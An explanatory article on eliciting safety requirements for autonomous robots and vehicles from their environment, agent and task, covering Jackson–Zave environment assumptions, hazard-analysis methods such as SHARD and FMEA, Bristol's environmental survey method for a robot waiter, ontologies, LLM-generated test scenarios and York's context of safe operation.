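# Eliciting safety requirements for autonomous systems from the agent, its environment and its task

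## Safety requirements and the three things they depend on

A safety requirement states what a system must or must not do to keep the risk of harm acceptable. Two examples are "the car shall stop before it reaches a person standing in its lane" and "the robot arm shall not move while the guard is open". Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the surroundings. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, depending on conditions in the surroundings. For example, a drone's loss of power in flight is a hazard because the drone can kill someone if it falls on a crowded street, even though it would only break if it fell in an empty field.

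Elicitation is the work of finding out what the requirements are, before and during design. Engineers can rarely get safety requirements just by asking for them. Customers can describe the job they want done, but few can list the ways a machine doing it might hurt someone, so engineers have to look for those dangers themselves.

Safety requirements are harder to find for autonomous systems. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, a study from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) call a robot autonomous if it can do at least one of the following: adapt to changes in its surroundings, plan for future events, learn new tasks, or make informed decisions without human intervention. A robot with any of these abilities makes some decisions during its work that its designers would otherwise have made in advance. What it must do to be safe therefore depends on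 the agent (the system with its abilities and limits), the environment (the surroundings it meets) and the task (what people ask it to do there).

Many countries legally require manufacturers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, in UK practice a manufacturer must be able to show objectively that a harm was not foreseeable, that further safety measures were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside the scope of its undertaking. Foreseeability and scope are difficult to settle for a mobile robot because it may encounter almost anything.

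### One car, four stopping distances

A short calculation shows why nobody can settle the requirement by studying the machine alone. A car that has to stop for an obstacle first travels on at full speed while it reacts, and then slows until it stands still. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration under full braking. Take a reaction time of 1 second, and decelerations of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. These are round figures for illustration; tyres, slope and surface all shift them.

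| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36.5 m | 51.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 13.3 m | 17.0 m |

The car must detect an obstacle from at least the distance in the table, so each distance is also a requirement on its sensors. The longest distance is nearly four times the shortest, although the car is the same in every cell. The distance depends on the environment, such as whether it is raining, and on the task, such as whether the car is making deliveries on 30 km/h streets or driving on a 60 km/h main road. It also depends on the agent, since software that reacts in half a second shortens the distance by 8.3 m at 60 km/h.

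Suppose the engineers test only on dry roads and fit a sensor with a range of 36.5 m. In the rain, at 60 km/h, the car travels 16.7 m before it starts braking, which leaves 19.8 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h, even though no part has failed and the software has no bug. The engineers could fit a sensor that reaches 51.4 m, limit the car to about 49 km/h on wet roads, or not let it drive in the rain. The first remedy changes the agent, the second its task and the third its environment, and each produces a different safety requirement.

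The formula itself assumes that the obstacle is stationary and visible, so none of the four values in the table covers a child who runs out from behind a van 10 m ahead.

### Assumptions, specification, requirement

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave this dependence a logical form in the 1990s. They divide the world into the machine, which the engineers build, and the environment, which is the part of the world that the machine interacts with. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, then separates three kinds of statement. A requirement R is a condition in the environment that the customer wants to be true. An environment assertion E is a condition that holds there whatever the machine does. A specification S describes how the machine behaves at its boundary, and mentions only what the machine can sense or control.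 The engineers have done their job when

E, S ⊢ R

that is, when R follows by deduction from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody has pressed a button. The control computer has no direct access to the car's position or speed. It can switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read a sensor at each floor, so the software's design has to rely on facts about the shaft. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it, and once the motor stops, a rising car coasts another 8 inches. The software can therefore cut the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, and the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the winding gear wears until the car coasts 12 inches, the same software stops the car nearly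 four inches above the floor, and passengers have to step down. Jackson warns about cases like this, where software can satisfy its specification and the result can still be a disaster.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) derives a specification for the software that controls a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so entries must never outnumber coins. The software can detect each coin and each push on the barrier, but not entries, and it can lock and unlock the turnstile. It cannot make anybody pay, so it has to prevent unpaid entries. A visitor must push before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until that one is through, so it is enough to keep pushes from outnumbering coins. Once the two counts are equal, the software has to lock the turnstile before the next push.

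The turnstile's software has 760 milliseconds to react to a push, because hydraulic damping delays entry by at least 750 milliseconds after a push, and at least 10 more pass before anyone can push again. This deadline comes entirely from the mechanism around the software, so the same code could let people in without paying on a turnstile with weaker damping.

The braking car fits the same pattern:

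- R: the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle in its lane.
- S: the software brings on full braking within one second of a detection.
- E: the car is travelling at no more than 60 km/h, its sensor detects every such obstacle at 36.5 m or more, and full braking slows it by at least 7 m/s².

On a dry road E is true and R follows. On a wet road the last part of E is false, so S no longer guarantees R, even if the programmers implemented S perfectly. Statements like those in E are environment assumptions, which must be true for the requirements to keep people safe. Zave has since summed up the position by saying that for requirements "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". This claim is about where requirements get their meaning, so engineers still need to know the agent, because its sensors and brakes determine which specifications it can meet.

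### Requirements and expectations

Some environment assumptions describe physics. Others depend on somebody doing something, and these deserve a name of their own. In a method built on goals, van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, break each goal down until a single agent can be responsible for each piece. If that agent is the software, they call the piece a requirement. If it is a person or device in the environment, they call it an expectation. (Their "requirement" is narrower than Jackson's R, which concerns the result in the world, whoever brings it about.)

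Their example is the emergency system of a nuclear power plant, which triggers coolant injection when water pressure falls below a set point. Pressure can also be that low during normal start-up and cool-down, when injection should stay off, and the software cannot monitor which phase the plant is in. One solution gives an operator two buttons. The operator presses "block" when the plant enters start-up or cool-down, and "reset" when it leaves. Obeying the buttons is a requirement on the software, but pressing them at the right times, and only then, is an expectation on the operator, and testing the software cannot show that the operator meets it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore negate each expectation and look for ways the negation could come true. The operator might press "block" at the wrong time, or forget "reset" and leave the plant running with its emergency injection overridden.

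The same exercise works on assumptions about things. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde applies it to an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises. The design assumes that a rising engine speed means the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to start. The deduction is valid, but this premise is wrong, because switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed. On a hot day, the brake may therefore release when the driver does not want to move. He also cites, after Jackson, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. He writes that the trouble there might have come from an implicit belief that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when tyres aquaplane. He offers this as a possible cause, not as an accident finding.

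### How conventional hazard analysis works

Engineers can use logic to show that a requirement follows from its premises, but not to decide which requirements to write down. For that they use hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards, their causes and their consequences. Dogramadzi and colleagues concede that no such search can guarantee completeness, because a system's working life and environment have no fixed limits. The established methods aim to cover every logical type of hazard, but analysts must identify the particular events using their own knowledge and intuition.

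Functional hazard assessment comes from aviation. Analysts take the list of functions that the system has to perform and imagine three failure conditions for each:

- the function fails to operate as or when intended;
- it operates when nobody intended it to;
- it malfunctions, for instance by giving misleading output.

They discard the implausible failures and work out the consequences of the rest in each phase of flight, because the same failure can be trivial in cruise and fatal on landing. They rate severity by how many people the failure would injure and how badly. Where the risk is too high, they redesign the function or add safeguards.

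HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. Analysts start by listing whatever crosses the system's boundary (fluids, energy, forces, data), then apply guide words to each item, which are prompts such as "more", "less", "reverse" or "late". For example, "more" applied to pressure gives high pressure, and "reverse" applied to flow gives backflow. The analysts discard combinations that make no sense and trace the effects of the rest.

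The University of York adapted the procedure to software under the name SHARD, with guide words drawn from a survey of how computers and programs fail: omission, commission, early, late, coarse and subtle. Omission means a service does not come when it should, and commission means it comes when it should not. A coarse error is an illegal value, such as a distance of -4 m. A subtle error is a legal but wrong value, such as 40 m for an obstacle 25 m away, so a range check will not catch it.

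Analysts record the results in a table with a row for each pairing of element and guide word. Dogramadzi and colleagues give a specimen row for an unnamed "Function A" of a robot, set out here from top to bottom:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element | Function A |
| Guide word | Omission |
| Phase | Normal operation |
| Failure | The function does not operate when intended |
| Consequence | The robot fails to perform its service |
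| Severity | Marginal |
| Causes | Faults or design errors in the subsystems that perform the function |
| Possible corrections | User action; a redundant subsystem; a diverse function |
| Recommendation | The system shall incorporate a diverse function for Function A |

A diverse function does the same job in a different way, so one design error is less likely to disable both. The row ends with a new requirement, which is what the analysis is meant to produce. The next example pairs the same function with "commission" during a protective stop. Here the function prevents the robot from stopping safely, users or bystanders may suffer major injuries, and the severity rises to critical.

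Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) comes later in a project, when a detailed design exists. Analysts work out how each component could fail and trace the effects upwards. The Bristol laboratory applied it to a search-and-rescue robot and extended it to the people working alongside the robot. If the camera fails while an operator is driving the robot remotely, the robot cannot recover without a repair, and the analysts rated that failure critical. The same project also revealed an expectation of the kind van Lamsweerde describes. The designers had assumed that a rescuer who hands the robot a piece of rubble knows how large a piece its gripper can hold. A tired rescuer may get this wrong, so the expectation became a requirement that the robot's software assess the piece.

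Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with one failure and working down through "and" and "or" branches to the basic events that could cause it. Analysts then look for the smallest combinations of events that would be enough to cause the failure. If they have a probability for each basic event, they can calculate the probability of the failure. Getting those probabilities was the weak point in the rescue project. Reliability tests supply failure rates for hardware, but rates for software modules and human error are far harder to find, and even the hardware may not perform as published in a disaster zone. Analysts also have to predict all the basic events, which the Bristol team managed for a semi-autonomous robot in a restricted scenario but thought difficult for a fully autonomous one.

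### Why the analysis could start from the system

All of these methods begin with a model of the system's functions, boundary or parts. Dogramadzi and colleagues justify this by arguing that an internal fault can affect safety only if it changes what the system does at its boundary, so a complete list of failures, by function or by interface, includes every failure that matters. The argument is sound, but it covers only failures. The car that hits an obstacle in the rain has no failed function, and the analysis includes the wet road only if somebody thinks to list "driving in rain" as a phase. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method, extends the search to control actions that are unsafe even when every component works.

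For a long time the gap mattered less because something outside the analysis filled it. The designers of a chemical plant choose every pipe that leads into it, and a fence keeps the public out. A conventional factory robot works in a cage. An airliner meets storms and other traffic, but its pilots deal with whatever the list of functions left out. The analysts could rely on many expectations, in the sense used above, because trained people or physical barriers met them.

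When an autonomous system takes over part of an operator's work, the expectations the operator used to meet become requirements on the machine. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report on a workshop at which some 30 specialists compared 11 case studies. They conclude that most deployed autonomous systems still work under heavy constraints: a bounded site, limited contact with people, or simplified functions. A maintenance robot on a solar farm, for example, works inside a fence. They regard such limits as a legitimate engineering choice that often makes safe, certifiable deployment possible. Their conclusion is expert judgement, not a market survey, but it suggests that a good safety record on a closed site is weak evidence of safety on an open one.

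Elicitation changes when a system is no longer fenced off. Farrell and colleagues point out that the people a system affects may be neither its buyers nor its users; a household robot has to cope with adults, children and pets. Many systems also contain machine-learning components whose limits non-experts do not understand, so a customer may ask for something the component cannot reliably do. In a partly unpredictable setting, there may be no complete record of the truth to test against, so Farrell and colleagues want coping with uncertainty to be a written requirement in its own right. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, is based on the premise that engineers must consider the whole system and its environment together. Its method therefore describes the system's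 surroundings, autonomous capabilities and operating scenarios together.

Nobody can complete such a description at the start of a project. Hazard analysis already proceeds in stages, from a preliminary study of a few abstract functions to FMEA on a finished design. Software engineering has a general pattern for working this way, the spiral model, which Barry Boehm published in 1988 as an alternative to processes that fix all requirements before building. In each round, the developers set objectives and constraints, list alternative ways of meeting them, evaluate the alternatives, and tackle the largest risks, often with a prototype. They then build and check a more detailed version of the product and plan the next round, which begins only after a review. They decide what to do next, and how much effort to give it, based on how much risk remains. Boehm mainly had project risks in mind, such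 as an unrealistic schedule or a product that nobody wants, but the loop also works for the risk of harm. Analysts search a rough design for hazards, the hazards they find become requirements, and the next design has to meet those requirements before the analysts search again.

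## A robot waiter in Bristol: hazards outside the robot's task

In April 2011 a team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory began looking for hazards in the rough design of a robot waiter. The laboratory was helping to draft ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots that includes a list of common hazards, and the team hoped to add to the list. They also wanted to know how well methods from conventional industry suit an autonomous robot. The sessions produced useful requirements but hardly covered anything in a café unrelated to serving drinks. The team therefore devised a method called Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), and by the end of 2012 had tried it on three robot designs.

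### From a drinks order to a list of failures

The team first described the waiter's job with hierarchical task analysis, a technique from the study of human operators. Analysts split a task into sub-tasks, split those again, and write a plan for each level that orders the steps. The team divided delivering a drink into seven sub-tasks: wait for a customer, take the order, get the drink, deliver it, ask whether the customer is satisfied, deal with a drink that is unavailable, and deal with a customer who has gone. In the last case, the robot searches around the table for a fixed time, then takes the drink back to the bar.

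A task list does not show what might go wrong inside the robot, and no detailed design existed yet, so the team borrowed a general model of an agent from NASA Goddard. The model divides an agent into eight processes, including perceptors, which turn sensor signals into information; effectors, such as motors; a store for the agent's picture of the world; and an execution process, which chooses the next action. The team worked out which processes each sub-task needs so they could trace a failure to a likely cause.

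They also wrote down assumptions about the surroundings. The floor is flat, with no stairs to climb. Cups are stiff and have lids but no handles. If a drink spills at the bar, a drain catches it or the staff promptly clean it up, so nothing reaches the main floor.

In six sessions between April and June 2011, the team applied SHARD's guide words to the tasks. They did not try every pairing of task and guide word because that would have taken too long. Dogramadzi and colleagues do not give the total number of hazards, but they print a sample of nine failures, all from the step in which the robot picks up the drink. Five of the nine are shown here.

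| Failure at the bar | Consequence | The team's response |
|---|---|---|
| The arm does not move | No service, but no effect on safety | Assumption: stiff cups with lids and no handles |
| The wrist does not reach the right place | The robot knocks over other drinks | Assumption: the bar table keeps spills off the floor |
| The arm drives into the table | Damage to arm and table; spilt drinks | Requirement: proximity sensors on the arm |
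| The gripper holds the cup in the wrong position | The cup spins and spills | Requirement: a gripper that prevents spinning, for example one with four fingers |
| The storage door does not open | The arm smashes into the door; drink and sharp pieces on the floor | Requirement: away from the bar, the robot stops and signals a spillage |

The second row assumes that the bar table has a drain, so the robot's design does not change. In a café whose bar has no drain, somebody would have to reconsider the hazard in that row.

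None of the nine consequences mentions a person. The sample covers only one step at the bar, so it cannot prove that the whole analysis overlooked people, but Dogramadzi and colleagues call it representative, and they noticed a similar gap during the sessions. The guide words helped them find a wide range of internal errors, but the only things outside the robot that came up were those already in the task list, such as customers, drinks and tables.

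The team still kept discussing the room, because they could not rate a failure without knowing what the robot would run into. If a motor fault sent the robot across the café too fast, it might knock over a chair, or it might injure a child seriously enough to justify a new safety feature. SHARD gave the team no systematic way to list what might be in the room.

Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in other teams' published analyses of a robot that helps people stand up and walk, and of a therapeutic robot for disabled children. Both analyses covered the planned tasks and nothing else that the robot might encounter. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that guide words such as SHARD's can look so complete that a manufacturer believes the assessment is complete too.

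### Mission and non-mission interactions

Dogramadzi and colleagues use "mission tasks" for the tasks a robot must do for its job, and "non-mission tasks" for everything else it must do to stay in working order and avoid causing harm, whether busy or idle. An encounter with something unrelated to its job is a "non-mission interaction". *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) gives examples for the waiter: a hole in the floor, a child who is not there to order drinks, a pet, or a guide dog.

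The distinction also separates automatic systems from autonomous ones. A driverless train is automatic because fences and supervisors deal with almost everything except the driving. A robot waiter has to cope by itself in a room that nobody has prepared for it. The Bristol team suggest a rough scale of autonomy, which rises with the number of non-mission interactions a system must handle without help.

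They expect non-mission tasks to make up most of what such a robot must be able to do. They have no count to support this, but if they are right, most of the safety work concerns tasks that appear nowhere in the robot's specification. Having to handle so many extra tasks also makes autonomy expensive to develop, so a simpler robot with a human supervisor may sometimes be the better choice.

### How the survey works

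In ESHA, analysts study the surroundings first and the robot's internal failures afterwards. A list of everything in a café could never be complete, so the team classified things by properties that a robot's sensors might detect. The examples below come from a later study of a care home.

| Group | Guide words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features: the background and its conditions | Terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | Corridor, polished tiles, full-height mirror, humidity |
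| Obstacles and simple objects: things without a purpose of their own | Point, linear, surface and volumetric obstacles; the last may be immovable, movable or moving | Lamp, cable, spilt beads, bookcase |
| Agents: things that move with a purpose | Automatic systems, other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, cat, visitor |

The team argue that these groups leave nothing out. Whatever the robot perceives is either background or an object, and every object looks like a point, a line, a surface or a solid. A moving object moves either with or without a purpose. The category "other features" includes any background feature that the first four guide words do not cover.

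Analysts then fill in a worksheet:

1. They take a guide word and list the things of that kind that the robot could meet, whether or not these have anything to do with its job.
2. For each thing, they write down what the robot should normally do, such as approach it, avoid it or drive over it.
3. They apply a failure keyword. One of the trial groups used "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction".
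4. They describe the failure and its consequence.
5. They propose safety measures, which become requirements on the robot.

The care-home study sorts the measures into three types, in line with existing robot standards. Inherent measures are built-in properties, such as a weak motor or soft materials. Safeguards are active functions, such as a speed controller. The third type, instructions to users, is for cases where neither is possible.

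### A child in the café

The following example uses invented figures and does not come from the Bristol worksheets. The guide word is "humans" and the object is a child. Normally the robot carries a drink across the café and keeps clear of the child.

| Keyword | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to interact | The sensor scans at table height and misses a child sitting on the floor | The robot drives into the child |
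| Too little interaction | The robot detects a running child but brakes too late | The child collides with a moving robot and falls |
| Too much interaction | The robot mistakes a wave for an order and follows the child | The child plays with the robot and traps a hand in the storage door |

To turn the middle row into a requirement, the analysts need to know how far away the robot must detect the child. Suppose the robot travels at speed v, reacts after a time t and brakes at a, while the child runs towards it at speed u. The robot is standing still before they meet only if the gap at the moment of detection is at least

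g = v·t + v²/(2a) + u·(t + v/a)

The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance, and the last is the distance the child covers while the robot stops. Suppose the robot brakes gently, at 1 m/s², because it is carrying a drink. If it is moving at 0.6 m/s and reacts in 0.5 seconds, it needs 0.48 m and 1.1 seconds to stop. A child running at 2 m/s covers 2.2 m in that time, so the gap must be about 2.7 m. A first draft of the requirement might read: "While moving at up to 0.6 m/s, the robot shall detect an approaching child from at least 2.7 m away and stop."

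This draft relies on the environment assumption that no child runs faster than 2 m/s, but many do. It also fails when a child runs out from behind a table 1 m away, because the child covers that metre before the robot reacts. Driving more slowly cannot prevent this collision, so the analysts need to add a requirement that a collision at the robot's top speed shall not injure a child. The designers could meet it with a lower top speed, a lighter body or a soft shell.

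A guide dog would need its own rows. For example, the dog and its owner are joined by a harness, so a robot that treats them as two separate obstacles might try to drive between them.

### Trials on three robots

The first people outside the team to use ESHA were researchers from INTRO, a European project that trained young researchers in human–robot interaction, at a workshop in Bristol in September 2011. Four of them spent just under two hours on the robot waiter and soon found hazards missing from the SHARD sample. They listed water and broken glass on the floor, where the robot might slip and fall over, and asked for a sensor that detects irregularities in the floor. They also listed a doorstep, which could make the robot fall and hit somebody, and proposed a sensor pointing at the floor and a café without small steps.

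Both findings conflict with assumptions from the spring sessions that spills at the bar would not reach the main floor and that the floor was flat. When analysts ask what lies on the floor, they also test the designers' assumptions. The comparison is rough, however, because different people did the two analyses and the ESHA group needed help from the method's inventors. The participants disregarded one column of the worksheet because it was hard to fill in, and they asked for clearer guidance on the order of the steps.

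Another workshop session dealt with a search-and-rescue robot for collapsed buildings. The group recorded burning rooms, exposed electrical cables and the edge of a vertical drop as hazards. The robot's normal interaction with the drop is to avoid it, and the failure is driving over the edge, which may injure people below. The group proposed scanning the terrain with several kinds of sensor, fitting hooks to the back of the robot to catch the edge, and securing the robot with an explosive bolt. Using an explosive charge near trapped people and open fire would need its own hazard analysis. The participants said that the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed, but Dogramadzi and colleagues concede that nobody in the search-and-rescue work knew enough about real rescues to judge the hazards with confidence.

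The longest trial was a master's project in 2012 on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The user walks with one hand on top of the robot, which uses touch to adjust its pace. The student brainstormed a long list of things found in a care home and filled in worksheets for some of them. Fellow students and supervisors helped in several sessions. Because the student did not survey a real home, Dogramadzi and colleagues consider the list insufficient for a commercial product.

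The student's entry for a staircase shows how much the method can yield and how much depends on the analyst. The robot has wheels and cannot climb stairs, so the failure is that it does not notice them or mistakes them for a wall. It might tumble down, hit the user, or burn somebody with a wheel that keeps spinning. The student proposed a protective stop, a downward-pointing sensor, training for users, a baby gate and a care home without stairs. The printed consequences omit the obvious one for this design, that the user, with one hand on the robot, falls down the stairs with it. The student also classed the baby gate and a caution sign as inherent measures, although the study defines inherent measures as properties of the robot. In van Lamsweerde's terms, both are expectations on the care home, whose staff would have to keep the gate shut.

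### Can the survey be complete?

As with the established methods, the Bristol team claim completeness only for the categories. They admit that their choice of categories is arbitrary, though guided by an understanding of the problem. Harper, a member of the team, and Caleb-Solly write in their 2021 paper that nobody formally derived the guide words from first principles, so there is no rigorous basis for claiming that they cover everything. The scheme began with the images that objects might leave on a robot's sensors, mainly its cameras.

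The categories overlapped in the trials. The care-home list includes water on the floor as both an ambient condition and a surface obstacle, and the rescue group listed fire as both an ambient condition and a point obstacle. Listing a hazard twice does no harm, but the definitions were evidently less exclusive in practice than the team intended.

A classification can cover everything without helping people find hazards. Dividing the contents of a café into red things and things that are not red, for example, would not help anyone think of a guide dog. None of the trials measured how much the guide words helped people find hazards. No second group analysed the same robot for the same length of time without them, and nobody checked the results against an independent list of hazards. Harper and Caleb-Solly report that participants in later workshops generally responded well. They add that most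 were robotics researchers and students, who may welcome any structure because they have little experience of hazard analysis.

The robot also has to cope with combinations of hazards, such as a running child on a wet floor. By a rough count, the care-home list has some 70 entries. With three failure keywords each, that makes 210 rows, or 35 hours of work at ten minutes a row. The 2,415 pairs of entries would make 7,245 rows and take about 1,200 hours, and the 54,740 possible groups of three are too many to analyse. Analysts can skip most combinations as irrelevant, but they have to decide which ones.

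Dogramadzi and colleagues think designers can credibly claim to have identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards only for a robot that does a few tasks in predictable places. They expect that a more sophisticated robot will have to recognise unfamiliar features itself and work out how to stay safe around them. Some safety requirements would then be elicited during operation, when nobody can review them before the robot acts on them.

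### Everything reasonably practicable

A manufacturer may be able to show that it did enough even if nobody can show that a list of hazards is complete. Harper and Caleb-Solly base their safety argument on the manufacturer's legal duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". They judge what is reasonable by the standard of a competent safety engineer, so the argument fails if such an engineer could plausibly have identified a hazard that the developer overlooked.

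They prefer this to the usual method of estimating the probability of harm and comparing it with a target. The estimate is wrong if it leaves out a hazard. Tests are also too short. By a common statistical rule, a system that runs for n hours without a dangerous failure has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n per hour. To show a rate below one in a million hours, a single robot would have to run for about 340 years. Simulation is faster, but if an event never happens in the simulator, nobody can tell whether it is rare or the simulator cannot produce it.

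The legal argument suits the waiter because it requires a reasonable search, which people can carry out. One weak point is the evidence, which Harper and Caleb-Solly explain must be objective. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to the quality of its staff or how they conducted the analysis, yet the results of the trials depended heavily on who did the analysis and what they knew about rescues or care homes. The guide words would have to make up for such differences, and nobody has shown that they can. Harper and Caleb-Solly also acknowledge that a risk may remain unacceptable after a developer has done everything practicable, and they leave legislators to decide the limit of acceptable risk.

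### Formal descriptions of the surroundings

Harper and Caleb-Solly turn to ontologies to give the guide words a firmer basis. An ontology here is a formal catalogue of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules that always hold among them. They want one whose categories are complete and do not overlap, which would also limit the number of combinations. It should cover parts and wholes, events, causes and agents. It should also cover boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road, because people and robots behave differently on either side of them.

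Their plan has three layers. The foundation defines the most abstract kinds of entity, the middle layer describes a domain such as road traffic, and the top layer covers one type of application, such as assistive robots. They compared four existing frameworks for the foundation and chose the Unified Foundational Ontology. Its basic division of individual things into those that persist and those that happen is logically incomplete, so they propose to repair it with categories from another framework.

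The 2021 paper describes work in progress and reports no evaluation. Harper and Caleb-Solly expect to complete the foundation but to have gaps from the middle layer onwards, because nobody can list every road that junctions, bends and straight sections could form. Guide dogs and doorsteps belong in the layers where they expect gaps, so a complete foundation would not by itself have helped the student in the care home. They claim a more modest benefit, that analysts would know where their description is incomplete.

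Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden, with colleagues from Bombardier Transportation and Saab, use an ontology to derive requirements directly. In *An Environment-Driven Ontological Approach to Requirements Elicitation for Safety-Critical Systems*, Zhou, Hänninen and colleagues first collect environment assumptions from standards, checklists, failure reports and experts. They organise these into an ontology and add rules that link conditions to requirements. They then describe a particular system's surroundings and apply the rules.

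Their example is a train that catches fire in a tunnel. If the tunnel has an evacuation exit, the rule requires independent brakes so that the train can stop for passengers to get out. If there is no evacuation exit, the rule requires an independent source of torque so that the train can drive out of the tunnel. Because the rule ties each requirement to an assumption, engineers can see which requirements to revisit when the train moves to another line.

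A rule is reliable only if the facts entered for it are correct. Zhou and colleagues mention a tunnel whose exit is out of use, which the railway's operators know but the safety engineers do not. Their ontology has a yes-or-no entry for the exit, which somebody has to keep up to date. The approach preserves knowledge that people already have, and a hazard that nobody has recorded will not trigger a rule. The tunnel is a preliminary example, and the researchers left case studies on real railways for later.

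### Edge cases from language models

Harper and Caleb-Solly also suggest turning the hazards found with ESHA into test scenarios for a simulator. People cannot write out every arrangement of tables, chairs and customers by hand, but a language model can propose hundreds. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tested this idea at the University of York in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. An edge case is a rare situation near the limits of the conditions engineers designed a system to handle.

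The experiment runs entirely on a laptop. A simulated robot, which learned to navigate by trial and error, has to visit numbered tiles in order around the edge of a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model receives a description of the room, the robot and its requirements, and proposes layouts of obstacles and tiles. Another model criticises each layout, the first revises it, and the simulator runs the result 50 times. If the robot completes 45 or fewer runs, collides more than 24 times or reaches fewer than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the program requests similar layouts. Otherwise it requests different ones.

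Hodge and colleagues generated 512 layouts in this way and compared them with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed about four in five runs on the random layouts. On the language models' layouts, it completed fewer runs and collided more often. In one of the hardest layouts, with obstacles crowded around the starting point, it collided 144 times in 50 runs. The random layouts covered the possible arrangements better, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both kinds.

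The comparison probably overstates the language models' advantage. They generally chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most that the instructions allowed, and sometimes placed more than ten obstacles. The random layouts had a minimum of one or five obstacles and a maximum of ten, so some of the extra collisions may come from crowding alone. A set of random layouts with ten obstacles and twenty tiles would have shown how much the models' choice of arrangement added.

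Hodge and colleagues make progress on combinations, but not on finding new kinds of hazard. Their file format describes only stationary obstacles and tiles, so the models could not have included a guide dog. They plan to add moving obstacles. Even with stationary obstacles, the simulation revealed a missing requirement. The robot cannot recognise when it is boxed in, so it keeps trying to get out until time runs out, or pushes an obstacle aside. In a café the obstacle could be a pushchair, and a robot waiter with this flaw would need a requirement to stop and call for help when it finds no free path.

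## An office delivery robot in York: requirements built up in a spiral

While the Bristol survey starts with a long list of whatever a robot might meet, Matt Osborne and Richard Hawkins at the University of York start with almost nothing and add detail only when a safety analysis shows they need it. They tried this on robots the university was developing to carry small packages around an office building. Anybody in the building could call a robot and send a package with it.

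### Environment, agent and task in one description

Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that engineers can show a system to be safe only within a defined context. They call this the context of safe operation and divide it into three parts, corresponding to the environment, the agent and the task.

| Part | Corresponds to | Examples for the parcel robot |
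|---|---|---|
| Operational domain model (ODM) | Environment | Corridors, doors, furniture, light |
| Autonomous capabilities | Agent | Detecting objects, planning a path, changing speed |
| Operating scenarios | Task | Following a planned path when a door or a person is in the way |

The match is not exact, because the ODM also includes the hours when the robot may run and the places the customer has put out of bounds. These limit the task as much as they describe the surroundings.

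Osborne and Hawkins analyse the agent, its environment and its task together, because an analyst can't judge whether a failure matters from any one of them alone. Their example is a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. If the shuttle's front LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) fails, the analyst has to know what the shuttle is doing, what is on the road, and whether a junction or pedestrian crossing lies ahead to judge the danger. Heavy rain that starts halfway through the trip may change that judgement. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, make a similar point about a humanoid robot that could work in a retirement home or a factory. The robot may be physically the same in both places, but the hazards and the ways of dealing with them differ.

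Engineers usually write the three descriptions separately, which Osborne and Hawkins regard as a mistake. For example, one team might write that the robot will work in all light levels, while another chooses a camera that needs daylight and a third plans evening deliveries. Each description looks reasonable by itself, and the danger appears only when somebody reads all three together. They also complain that the level of detail is inconsistent. A description with too little detail may leave out an encounter that the developers could have foreseen, while one with too much makes the few facts that matter for safety hard to find.

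### What counts as an operational design domain

Carmakers call the conditions in which an automated driving function should work its operational design domain, or ODD. Osborne and Hawkins decided against using the term because people mean different things by it. They quote six definitions, four of which lead to different answers for a simple case such as an icy road.

| Definition of an ODD, in short | Is an icy road inside it? |
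|---|---|
| The conditions that engineers designed the function for | Only if they designed for ice |
| Everything that the vehicle can meet on the road | Yes, wherever roads freeze |
| Some of the situations that a human driver could deal with | Possibly, if a human driver could cope |
| The domain in which the vehicle can operate safely | Only if the car is safe on ice |

Under the second definition, a car that skids off an icy road was within its ODD the whole time. Under the fourth, a car is safe within its ODD by definition, so claiming that it is safe there gives a buyer no information.

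Osborne and Hawkins also disagree with other researchers about what belongs in an ODD. Czarnecki, at the University of Waterloo, allows an ODD to limit the vehicle's behaviour and internal state as well as its environment. Osborne and Hawkins think limits on behaviour and internal state belong with the other safety requirements. In Jackson's terms, they want to separate assertions about the environment from the specification of the machine. Their own ODM doesn't separate the two entirely, because it includes no-go areas for the robot. They explain that the customer imposes these areas and that any safety benefit is unintentional.

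Gyllenhammar and colleagues use the ODD to limit the safety analysis to what is necessary. Osborne and Hawkins instead want the analysis to be complete, with the model as detailed as the analysis requires.

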